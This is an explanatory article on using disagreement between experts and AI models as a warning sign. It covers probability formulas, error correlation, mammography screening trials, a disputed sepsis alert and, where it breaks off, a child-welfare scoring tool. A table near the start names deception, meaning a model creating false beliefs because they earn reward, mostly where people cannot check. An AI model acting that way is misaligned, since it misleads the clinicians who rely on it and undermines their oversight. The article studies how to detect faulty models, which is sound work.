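# Using human-AI disagreement to detect when a model should be distrusted

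## What a disagreement between an expert and a model can show

Human-AI disagreement occurs when a qualified person and an AI model give different answers to the same case. Researchers study it as a possible warning sign, because a diagnostic model that competent doctors keep contradicting may have learned something wrong. But the doctors may be wrong instead, or they may have information the model lacked. In cancer screening, a biopsy or a later tumor often shows which answer was right. For other questions, such as whether a very long technical argument by an AI is sound, people may have no reliable way to find out.

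In the strict sense, an expert and a model disagree when they reach different answers, each before seeing the other's. An override occurs when a person sees the model's recommendation first and decides against it. The disagreement rate is the share of cases in which the expert and the model differ. The pattern of disagreement is how those cases are distributed across time, types of case, the direction of the difference, and people. The adjudicator is whatever settles who was right, such as a later outcome, a third expert or a formal proof check.

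### A disputed sepsis alert

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a dispute at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman came to the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital's protocol required staff to give intravenous fluids immediately after a sepsis flag. Adam Hart, the nurse who examined her, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not cope with the extra fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

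The physician decided only how to treat the patient, which didn't settle whether the alert was correct. Avoiding a large volume of fluid made sense for this patient whether or not she had sepsis, so the alert may have been correct and the fault may lie in the protocol that turned it into an order. The charge nurse's insistence looks like automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, but the nurse was also obeying a hospital rule.

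At least seven things could explain a dispute like this one.

| Explanation | In the sepsis case | What further cases would show |
|---|---|---|
| Chance model error | The model is sound in general and missed this time | Errors with no common feature |
| Misgeneralization: a model that did well in training applies a wrong rule, or pursues a wrong goal, in new situations while remaining competent | The model treats low blood pressure as a sign of infection even where kidney disease explains it | Errors that cluster among dialysis patients |
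| Deception: a model produces false beliefs in people because those beliefs serve what it was trained for or is pursuing | Hardly credible for a risk score; a live possibility for a system whose training rewards people's approval | Errors that favor whatever earns reward, mostly where people cannot check |
| Expert error | Hart misjudged her kidneys | Nurses lose similar disputes once outcomes are known |
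| Different information | Hart saw the catheter; the model had only the electronic record | Disputes that vanish when both sides have the same facts |
| Different goals | The model estimates the risk of sepsis; Hart wants to keep fluid out of her lungs | Two answers that are both correct, to different questions |
| No settled answer | Specialists would themselves split over fluids for this patient | Experts who differ from each other as often as from the model |

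The most common of these in hospitals is probably that the doctor and the model have different information. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models lack "a bunch of really important stuff", such as how patients walk and how they answer questions. The model can also have the advantage. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected the medication was failing. An OpenAI model, working from the patient's records, picked out a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and the model was right.

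A single dispute rarely shows which of these explanations is right. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, received a sepsis alert that she was sure was false. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that she thought the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukemia. Even if she was right, that one alert could have been bad luck. A run of false alerts on leukemia patients, with few on anyone else, would be much better evidence of misgeneralization. A run that began when the hospital opened a leukemia ward would also be much better evidence, because the new ward would cause a distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases a model is used on and those it was trained on.

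### Who is probably wrong in a single dispute

Some of this is arithmetic. Take a yes/no question that the expert answers correctly with probability *h* and the model with probability *m*. Assume that their errors are independent, so that an expert's mistake on a case makes a mistake by the model on the same case neither more nor less likely. With only two possible answers, expert and model differ exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. The model alone is wrong with probability (1 − *m*)*h*, and the expert alone with probability *m*(1 − *h*). Therefore:

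P(model wrong, given disagreement) = (1 − *m*)*h* / [(1 − *m*)*h* + *m*(1 − *h*)]

Suppose the expert is right 95% of the time and the model 80%. In 1,000 cases, the model alone errs in 190 and the expert alone in 40, so the model is wrong in 190 of their 230 disagreements, or 83%. If the expert is instead right 75% of the time and the model 90%, the model alone errs in 75 cases and the expert alone in 225, so the model is wrong in only 25% of their disagreements. Whenever the two are equally accurate, the model is wrong in half of them.

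A doctor's disagreement with a model can therefore change from evidence against the model to evidence against the doctor simply because the model has improved. This has already happened in parts of medicine. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the lupus story, compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians on the records of 79 emergency patients. Two other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model. At triage, when staff know least about a patient, o1 reached the exact or a very close diagnosis in 65.8% of cases, against 54.4% and 48.1% for the physicians. Two different diagnoses can both be wrong, but the formula still works for disputes in which exactly one side is right. In those disputes, it gives a 38% probability that the model is wrong when it disagrees with the better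 physician, and 33% when it disagrees with the other. By the time of admission, the better physician had nearly caught up, at 75.9% to the model's 79.7%, and the probability that the model is the one in error against that physician rises to 45%.

OpenAI's o1 is an old model, released in December 2024. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported in October 2026 on a Microsoft system that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. If a model is at least twice as accurate as the doctor and their errors are independent, the formula implies that the model is wrong in at most a third of the disputes where one side is right, however hard the cases are.

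These figures hold only if *h* and *m* describe cases like the one in dispute. A model's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to its accuracy on dialysis patients, and its accuracy may also differ between the patients it flags and those it doesn't. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimated for Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false positives. For a dispute over one of these alerts, *m* is therefore about 0.5, even if the system is right about nearly all the patients it doesn't flag. At *m* = 0.5 the formula reduces to *h*, so if a nurse judges an alert to be false, the chance that it is false equals the nurse's reliability in judging alerts.

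### From single disputes to a disagreement rate

Hospitals and developers often know how frequently people and a model differ long before they know who was right. Adding the two kinds of dispute gives the disagreement rate *d*:

*d* = *h*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *h*)

Anyone who knows *h* can solve this for the model's accuracy:

*m* = (*h* − *d*) / (2*h* − 1)

The trouble is in "anyone who knows *h*". Let the expert's true accuracy be 0.85 and the model's 0.90, so that the two disagree on 22% of cases. An analyst who sees only the 22% has to assume a value for the experts' accuracy, and the estimate for the model depends heavily on that choice:

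| Assumed expert accuracy | Estimated model accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 (true) | 0.90 (true) |
| 0.80 | 0.97 |

If the analyst assumes that *h* is 0.95, the estimate of the model's error rate nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%, because the analyst attributes some of the experts' mistakes to the model. The analyst then concludes that the model is much worse than the experts, when it is in fact better. The most common practice is to treat the expert's answer as the truth and count each disagreement as a model error. This is the extreme case, in which *h* is set to 1 and the model's estimated accuracy falls to 78%.

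Changes in the disagreement rate are somewhat safer to interpret than its level. If *d* climbs from 0.22 to 0.30 while the experts stay as good as they were, the estimate of *m* falls by 11 points for an analyst who has the correct value of *h* and by 9 for one who assumes 0.95. Both would notice that something had gone wrong, but they couldn't tell from the rate alone whether the model had deteriorated, the experts had become careless or harder cases had started to arrive. To find out, they would need an adjudicator to review a sample of cases.

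### When expert and model make the same mistakes

Both formulas assume that the expert's errors and the model's are independent, but there are good reasons to think they are correlated, meaning that the two tend to make mistakes on the same cases. A blurred scan is hard for both, and a model that learned from human labels may have learned the labelers' mistakes. When both are wrong on a yes/no question, they give the same answer, so these shared errors produce no disagreement.

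Their effect is easiest to see in another form of the first formula, one that holds whether or not errors are independent. Cases in which only the model is wrong outnumber those in which only the expert is wrong by exactly *h* − *m*, as a share of all cases, and the two groups together make up *d*. It follows that:

P(model wrong, given disagreement) = 1/2 + (*h* − *m*) / 2*d*

Shared errors reduce *d* without changing *h* − *m*, so the probability moves away from one half. Disagreements become rarer, and each one is stronger evidence that the less accurate side is wrong.

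How far it moves depends on how strongly errors coincide, and raw agreement is a poor measure of that. As *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) points out, two decision makers who are each right 95% of the time must agree about at least 90% of cases even if they never fail on the same one. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore proposed error consistency, which discounts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They count the share of cases that both sides get right or both get wrong, and compare it with the share expected from independent errors, *hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*):

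κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A κ of 0 means that errors coincide no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they always coincide. For yes/no questions, the actual disagreement rate equals the rate the formulas above give under independence, multiplied by (1 − κ). If the expert's accuracy is again 0.95 and the model's is 0.80, a κ of 0.2 lowers the disagreement rate from 23% to about 18% and raises the share of disagreements in which the model is wrong from 83% to 91%. An analyst who still assumed independence would estimate the model's accuracy at 0.85. Ignoring shared errors therefore makes the model look more accurate than it is, while overestimating the experts' accuracy makes it look less accurate. An analyst who makes both mistakes cannot count on them to cancel out.

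Geirhos and colleagues measured κ for object recognition. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. The researchers ran the same images through convolutional neural networks, then the standard kind of vision model. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ between two people averaged 0.33. Between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, it was 0.07, barely above chance. Between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, it was 0.71, so the two networks tended to fail on the same images as each other rather than the same images as people.

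Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) later reanalyzed these numbers in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. They proved that when two decision makers are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed overlap. They also found that even with 400 images, a 95% confidence interval for κ can span 0.2. The gap between humans and machines held up in their reanalysis, but many published differences between vision models did not. Unequal accuracy also limits how high κ can be, so a low value can partly reflect a difference in skill.

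Newer models have narrowed the gap between human and model errors without closing it. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared people and models on distorted images, grouped by how hard people found them. Models trained on pictures and text together came closest to human errors, but no model came near the level at which people matched each other. However, under moderate distortion, when a person and a model both got an image wrong, several models chose the same wrong label as the person almost as often as another person would. When there are more than two possible answers, a person and a model that are both wrong will usually disagree, which at least draws attention to the case, but if they choose the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to notice.

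Liu, Wei and colleagues measured a practical benefit of near-independence in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*. They used 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, labels from three human annotators who were right about 82% to 83% of the time, and thirteen image classifiers that scored between 84.5% and 90%. Pairing a classifier that was right on 85.0% of the images with a single human would give 95.8% accuracy if an ideal referee always picked the correct answer when either had it. Pairing the same classifier with a second one would give only 92.3%, although the second classifier was right 90% of the time and the human 82%. By the formula of Geirhos and colleagues, those totals imply a κ of about 0.10 between the human and the first classifier, and 0.56 between the two classifiers. They also imply that when only one of the human and the first classifier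 was right, it was the human 44% of the time, even though the classifier was more accurate overall.

No such referee exists in practice, so Liu and colleagues also tried a simple rule that keeps the classifier's answer when its confidence is high and takes the human's when it is low. That still beat pairing two classifiers. When a human and an AI do better together than either does alone, this is called complementarity. The rule resembles the reject option, which lets a model decline to answer when its confidence is too low, and learned deferral, which trains a system to decide whether the model or a human should answer. All these methods depend on how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. The strict standard is calibration, which means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The annotators in Liu and colleagues' study were crowdworkers labeling tiny pictures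 of frogs and trucks, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to radiologists.

Geirhos and colleagues' results on image classifiers may not carry over to language models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and language models on everyday reasoning problems. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and format, the answers of one small open model, gemma-4-12b, correlated with individual participants' answers as strongly as participants' answers correlated with each other. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that language models make broadly the same categories of reasoning error as people. This is weaker evidence, because two reasoners can make the same kinds of mistake on different problems. Models that learn from human writing could pick up human errors from it. In everyday reasoning, a low disagreement rate between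 people and a language model is therefore much less reassuring than a similar rate would be for the image classifiers.

Asking a second model to settle the dispute is of limited help, and even three models that disagree with the expert may provide little more evidence than one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to share errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters.

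### Disagreement without an answer key

Measuring κ and checking *h* both require knowing the correct answers. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) asks what can be inferred without them. If two experts give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree on every question, they could both be entirely right, entirely wrong, or anything in between.

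When two judges disagree on a question that has a correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least their disagreement rate. Human experts who compared chatbot answers for the MT-Bench benchmark agreed about 80% of the time. If each comparison has a correct answer, two experts who differ on 20% of them have error rates that sum to at least 20%, so at least one expert is wrong on at least 10% of the comparisons. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require knowing the subject or assuming that the experts' errors are independent. Corrada-Emmanuel uses the same principle to build alarms. A user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks every possible tally of correct answers. The alarm sounds if no tally would let all the judges meet that minimum.

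A disagreement alarm does not show which judge is wrong, and it may go off because the question has no correct answer. Statistical methods that go back to Dawid and Skene's 1979 work on grading doctors estimate each judge's error rate without an answer key, but the classic version assumes that judges err independently. When a human and a model make the same mistake, there is no disagreement for either approach to use.

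## Breast screening: radiologists and an AI reader

Breast screening provides the correct answers that those methods do without, although some arrive years later. Many European programs use double reading, in which two radiologists each examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) and decide whether the woman should come back for more tests. If they disagree, a panel, which may include them, decides. This step is called arbitration in Britain and a consensus conference in Germany and Norway. Some centers also send scans to the panel when both readers found them suspicious. A woman whom the panel recalls has more imaging and, if the suspicion remains, a biopsy, which shows whether she has cancer.

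If a woman is not recalled, she has no biopsy, so any cancer is found later. An interval cancer is diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next appointment, often because the woman notices a symptom. A next-round cancer is found at the next routine screen, two years later in Germany and Norway and three years later in the UK. Researchers can then check how each radiologist and the AI read the earlier mammogram. Follow-up also includes women on whom the radiologists and the AI agreed, so it reveals cancers that both missed.

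Radiologists disagree with each other often enough to provide a baseline for human-AI disagreement. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad et al., 2022) examined the records of 487,118 Norwegian women. Of the cancers that screening found, 23% had looked normal to one of the two radiologists who read the scans. The two radiologists disagreed about roughly 35,800 women, and further tests found cancer in 697 of them, or about 2%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these disputes because nearly all the disputed scans come from healthy women, so whoever raises the alarm is usually wrong, whether human or machine. A more useful measure is how much an alarm raises the chance of cancer, which depends on which reader raised it.

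The Norwegian records also show that a radiologist's suspicion can help predict cancer even after the consensus conference has dismissed it. Among women whose scans the conference dismissed, 3.9 per 1,000 developed an interval cancer within two years, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 among those whose scans both radiologists had called normal.

### Two directions of disagreement in Germany

The largest dataset on disagreements between radiologists and an AI comes from PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use a viewer with AI support, and at least one of the two readers used it for 260,739 women.

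The software intervened at the two ends of its scale. It tagged the least suspicious scans, 59% of those in the AI group, as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net". The radiologist first read the scan without help. If the radiologist called it normal, an alert marked the suspicious region and prompted a second look, and the radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion. Each alert therefore meant that the radiologist's unaided reading disagreed with the software's. The normal tag was visible in the worklist before anyone opened the scan, so a radiologist who found such a scan suspicious was overriding the software.

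Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses (9.1% of the alerts shown). Radiologists also sent 8,032 scans to a consensus conference although the AI had tagged them normal. The panels recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers (0.25% of the scans). The rate in the whole AI group was 0.64%, so women whose scans concerned a radiologist but not the AI were less likely to be diagnosed with cancer than the average woman screened.

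Part of this gap comes from where the developers set the thresholds. The model tagged a scan only when its score was very high or fairly low. It left the scans in between untagged, and on those it would have been wrong in more of its disagreements with radiologists. By disagreeing with the software, radiologists also caught 20 cancers that it had tagged normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher, compared with the 17.6% increase in the AI group.

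Radiologists may have looked less carefully at scans when they could see that the AI had tagged them normal, which would be automation bias. In the control group, radiologists working without the AI viewer found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had tagged normal in the background. In the AI group, they found 20 among 154,891, little more than half the rate. However, radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these scans to a consensus conference, the numbers of cancers are small, and radiologists chose which scans to read with AI. Experiments that deliberately give people wrong AI advice test for automation bias more directly.

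Of the 204 cancers that followed an accepted alert, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and that in some women never become dangerous. The AI was right that these cells were there, but a biopsy cannot show whether finding them helped the woman.

### The disputes nobody followed up

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Unless the second reader had independently found the same scan suspicious, no panel reviewed it and the woman had no further tests. If cancer had been as common among the rejected alerts as among the accepted ones, there would have been another 219 cases. Radiologists presumably did better than chance at choosing which alerts to reject, but nobody could say how much better, so 9.1% is a minimum. Eisemann and colleagues deferred analysis of the rejected alerts until after two to three years of follow-up.

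Verification bias arises here because researchers learn the outcome only in the disagreements that somebody chose to follow up, and that choice depends on the human judgment they are trying to test. A learned deferral system such as CoDoC can pick up this bias from its training data.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the GEMINI study of 10,889 women in Aberdeen. The radiologists finished their normal double reading, including any arbitration, before they saw the AI's result. In 1,345 cases the AI recommended a recall and the radiologists had not, and all of these cases went to an extra human review. The reviewers recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration.

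The reviewers also recorded why they turned down the other 1,290. In 54% of cases they compared the scan with an earlier mammogram and saw no notable change. In 30% the region the AI had marked looked benign, and in 7% it was calcium in a blood vessel. These are good reasons, but nearly two thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less, and three of the 11 cancers were found in reviews that short. When de Vries and colleagues published, they did not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to show how many of the 1,290 women had cancer.

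A German study shows how verification bias can affect a headline figure. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added an AI to the usual two radiologists for 15,356 women and sent the cases it flagged to the consensus conference. Of the 115 cancers detected, the AI found ten that the radiologists missed, and it missed 13 that they found. The study counted women as cancer-free if the conference did not recall them. The sensitivity of two radiologists plus AI, meaning the share of cancers they found, therefore had to be 100%, because the data included only the cancers that this combination had found.

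The table compares these disputes. For Lehnen and colleagues' study, the first two figures are differences between the totals with and without the AI.

| Who raised the alarm, and who did not | Disputes | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist; the other saw nothing (Martiniussen and colleagues, 2022) | 35,818 | 8,810 | 697 | 1.9% |
| AI; a radiologist had called the scan normal (Eisemann and colleagues) | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 9.1% |
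| At least one radiologist; the AI had tagged the scan normal (Eisemann and colleagues) | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 | 0.25% |
| AI; routine double reading had not led to a recall (de Vries and colleagues) | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 0.8% |
| AI; two radiologists had not flagged the scan (Lehnen and colleagues) | 861 | 149 | 10 | 1.2% |

Every figure in the last column is a minimum. Much of the difference between PRAIM and GEMINI comes from their thresholds, since the AI raised an alarm on 1.5% of scans in PRAIM and 14.6% in GEMINI. A disagreement is stronger evidence when the model rarely raises an alarm than when it does so often. The alerts in PRAIM also contradicted only one radiologist, while the alarms in the other two AI studies concerned scans that two radiologists had already passed.

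Panels may also treat an alarm differently when they know that a machine raised it. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 54,991 women, panels recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by a single radiologist but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. Among the recalled women, 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist and 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer. An AI flag was therefore about twice as likely as a single radiologist's to lead to a cancer diagnosis, even though panels acted on it a third as often. The panels seem to have required much stronger evidence to recall a woman flagged by the AI, so they may have dismissed some cancers that they would have pursued if a radiologist had raised the alarm.

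Studies can avoid verification bias by comparing whole screening programs instead of judging individual disagreements. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support and counted interval cancers in both groups, regardless of which reader had missed them. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This is good evidence that AI support did not lead radiologists to miss more cancers, but it cannot show whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed.

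### Ninety-three correct alarms that panels overruled

The other way is to run the AI on old mammograms from women whose later health is on record. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, did this by running Google's system on mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centers, most of whom had attended in 2016. They followed each woman's records for 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round. They used the two original readers' decisions in the human arm and replaced the second reader's with the AI's in the AI arm. Then 22 readers, working in pairs and unaware of the outcomes, arbitrated 8,732 cases. For cases in the AI arm, they could see the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas.

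Over the 39 months, 723 of the women were diagnosed with cancer. The original screening had found 352 of these cancers. Another 136 were interval cancers, and 235 were next-round cancers. The table gives the share of each group that each arm recalled. Before arbitration, a recall by either reader counts. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the arm did not recall.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
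|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

One human reader with the AI as second reader initially flagged more than twice as many of the interval and next-round cancers as two human readers did. Arbitration then removed most of this advantage. It raised specificity in the AI arm from 88.2% to 96.8% but cut detection of interval cancers from 32.4% to 8.8% and of next-round cancers from 34.0% to 8.1%. Warren and colleagues concluded that the AI arm was no worse than the human arm overall but did not lead to earlier detection.

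The panels overruled the AI's alarms on 2,400 women, of whom 93 had cancer and 2,307 did not, so 96% of these rejections were correct. A panel that dismissed every arbitrated case would have been right nearly as often, because 93% of those cases came from women without cancer. Rejecting the alarms was still sensible by the usual standards of screening. If the panels had upheld all 2,400, they would have recalled about 25 healthy women for each additional woman with cancer, compared with four for each woman with cancer among those they did recall in the AI arm.

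The readers had information the AI lacked, which explains some of the 93 cases. Earlier mammograms were available for 75% of them, compared with about half of all the cases that went to arbitration in the AI arm. The AI did not analyze earlier mammograms, and the readers knew it. A spot that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, so a panel has good reason to discount an alarm from a system that cannot make the comparison, but in these women that reasoning led to the wrong result. The AI's false marks may also have contributed. It drew an average of 1.27 boxes in places without cancer on the 93 scans, compared with 0.52 on the scans of all women with cancer.

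### When the AI is right for the wrong reason

Suppose the AI marks a harmless speck in a woman's left breast, a panel correctly dismisses it, and two years later she develops a tumor in her right breast. The usual scoring would count the AI as right and the panel as wrong, because it depends only on whether the AI recalled a woman who turned out to have cancer.

The AI often marked the wrong place. Warren and colleagues knew the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. The AI marked only the cancer in 24 of them, and the cancer along with other places in 20. Another four women had more than one cancer, and the AI found one of them. In the remaining 36 (43%), it marked the wrong place. A recall might still have led to the tumor, because further imaging can pick up more than the spot that prompted it, but the AI's mark gave the panel no good reason to look. If only correctly placed marks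 count, the AI's own detection rate falls from 27% to 16% for all interval cancers in the study, and from 29% to 15% for next-round cancers.

In a companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the same system on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services. It flagged 25.0% of the women who went on to have interval cancers, but also 5.7% of the women who stayed free of cancer. At that false-alarm rate, some of the flagged interval cancers will be coincidences, where the AI marked one spot and the tumor later appeared in another. Chance cannot explain most of the 25.0%, however, because the AI had marked the correct breast in 88.0% of those cases and the exact lesion in 58.1%.

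The location an AI marks also matters for detecting misgeneralization. A model could flag women who later develop cancer because it has learned some general sign of risk, or some quirk of the images, without having learned to detect tumors. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026), both of Google, say that checking locations can show whether a system relies on such spurious correlations. Google's system has had mixed results on location, and smaller studies of other systems are not much more reassuring. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 interval cancers, an AI had marked the right place in 35% and the wrong place in 24%. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, which covers women with earlier breast surgery or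 biopsy markers, reports that the AI had marked the wrong region in seven of the ten interval cancers for which it had given a raised score.

Follow-up can show that a woman developed cancer, but not that a competent reader should have seen it on her earlier scan. A tumor that appears two years after a scan may have been invisible on it or may not have existed yet. In the review of 46 interval cancers, radiologists who knew the outcome still judged 41% of the original scans to be truly negative. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* found no visible abnormality in 69% of such scans from a Swiss program, even in hindsight. So a panel that dismissed an AI alarm may have made no mistake that anyone could have corrected from the image, even if the woman later developed an interval cancer. If the AI marked the exact place where a tumor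 later appeared, and radiologists who knew the outcome still saw nothing on the scan, that would be good evidence that the AI had detected something they could not.

### Which lesions they disagree about

False alarms by AI follow a pattern that becomes visible only across many disagreements with radiologists. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 Norwegian mammograms that two AI models had both placed in the riskiest 5% but both radiologists had called normal. None of the women developed cancer in up to six years of follow-up. In about 70% of these scans, the models had marked only calcifications, small deposits of calcium that are common in healthy breasts. In a comparison group of 120 cancers with equally high scores, only 25% were calcifications alone, and 29% were spiculated masses, which have spiky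 edges and appeared in none of the false alarms.

When the AI and radiologists disagree, the AI is therefore more likely to be wrong about a few specks of calcium than about a spiky mass. Two other studies support this. When Warren and colleagues asked their readers where the AI was unreliable, 12 of 21 said it overcalled calcifications. Lehnen and colleagues, using a different product, found no cancers among the alarms based only on calcifications that the software had given its weaker scores. However, the Norwegian reviewers knew the women were healthy, which would have made it easier to call the marks harmless. They also relied heavily on earlier mammograms, rating 93% of the false alarms as plainly normal when they had these for comparison and 58% when they did not.

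There is much less evidence on missed cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 radiologists to describe 26 cancers on which an AI and at least one human reader had differed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those a human missed. The human-missed cancers also tended to look more suspicious in hindsight, although that difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that the AI overlooked small lesions, while people overlooked large ones they could have seen. However, the radiologists agreed poorly about what the images showed. The finding on size also may not hold for other systems, since the AI in the study by Lehnen and colleagues found 36 of the 39 smallest invasive cancers, while the average radiologist found 28.

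Lehnen and colleagues found a more worrying difference in the type of tumor. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI detected were of a slow-growing type, while four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type that is harder to treat. A tally of 10 cancers gained and 13 missed doesn't show this difference, and neither would a disagreement rate. The study included only 12 triple-negative cancers, of which the AI found eight and the average radiologist ten, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to record disputes by tumor type.

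### A shift that showed before any outcome

All these cases required waiting for a biopsy or years of follow-up, but Kelly and colleagues had a problem they needed to address sooner. In late 2023 and early 2024 they ran Google's system live at 12 London screening sites, where it processed 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. They had chosen its thresholds using data from 2016. After about two weeks they compared recall rates. At one of the two services, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, the rates were 12.3% and 5.3%.

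No outcomes were available yet, but the known frequency of cancer was enough to show that most of the additional alarms had to be false. Recall rates of 11.3% and 3.8% mean that the AI and the first reader disagreed about at least 7.5% of the women. In the earlier sample, only 1.7% of women had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, so hidden cancers could not explain a gap of that size. This comparison could not show whether the AI or the first reader was right about any particular woman.

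The cause was distribution shift. The changes since 2016 included a newer model of mammography machine, and in the older data the AI had already recalled 10.9% of women scanned on it, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor. The human readers had also changed and now raised fewer false alarms, which widened the gap further. The AI still ranked scans by suspicion about as well as before, so Kelly and colleagues raised the threshold for an alarm instead of retraining the model. They had aimed to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. At the first service, the AI then recalled 6.7% of women and the reader 4.7%, which met the target. At the second, the AI still recalled 10% and the reader 4.7%.

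Thresholds matter this much elsewhere too. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compared recall rates across six studies and concluded that whether AI raises or lowers recalls seems to depend on the threshold and on how panels settle disagreements, not on the algorithm. A hospital that wants to use the disagreement rate as an alarm therefore has to know that the threshold hasn't changed. It also has to wait before treating a change in the rate as a warning, because recall rates in the London trial varied considerably from week to week for both humans and AI. A smaller shift occurred in Aberdeen, where the AI flagged 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because of a software update to the mammography machines. The vendor had recommended recalibrating the system before the study began, but time and governance constraints prevented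 it.

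## Faulty models in use: child-welfare staff and doctors

Kelly and colleagues caught the shift in London because they were already comparing the AI's recall rate with the radiologists'. When nobody is making that comparison, the people who use a model may be the only ones able to notice that it has gone wrong. This was the situation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault fed wrong inputs to a tool that scores reports of child neglect. Staff kept making decisions while the tool showed them wrong scores. Researchers later worked out what the scores should have been, which let them check whether staff disagreed with the tool more often when it was wrong.

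### Shown scores and assessed scores

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline about a child, staff decide whether to "screen in" the report, meaning send a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped them decide. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the first version used more than 100 facts about each child's case, from records such as jail bookings, earlier welfare reports and mental health services. It predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not. Each prediction became a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score for any child on the report. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool marked the report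 as a "mandatory" investigation, although a supervisor could still decide against one.

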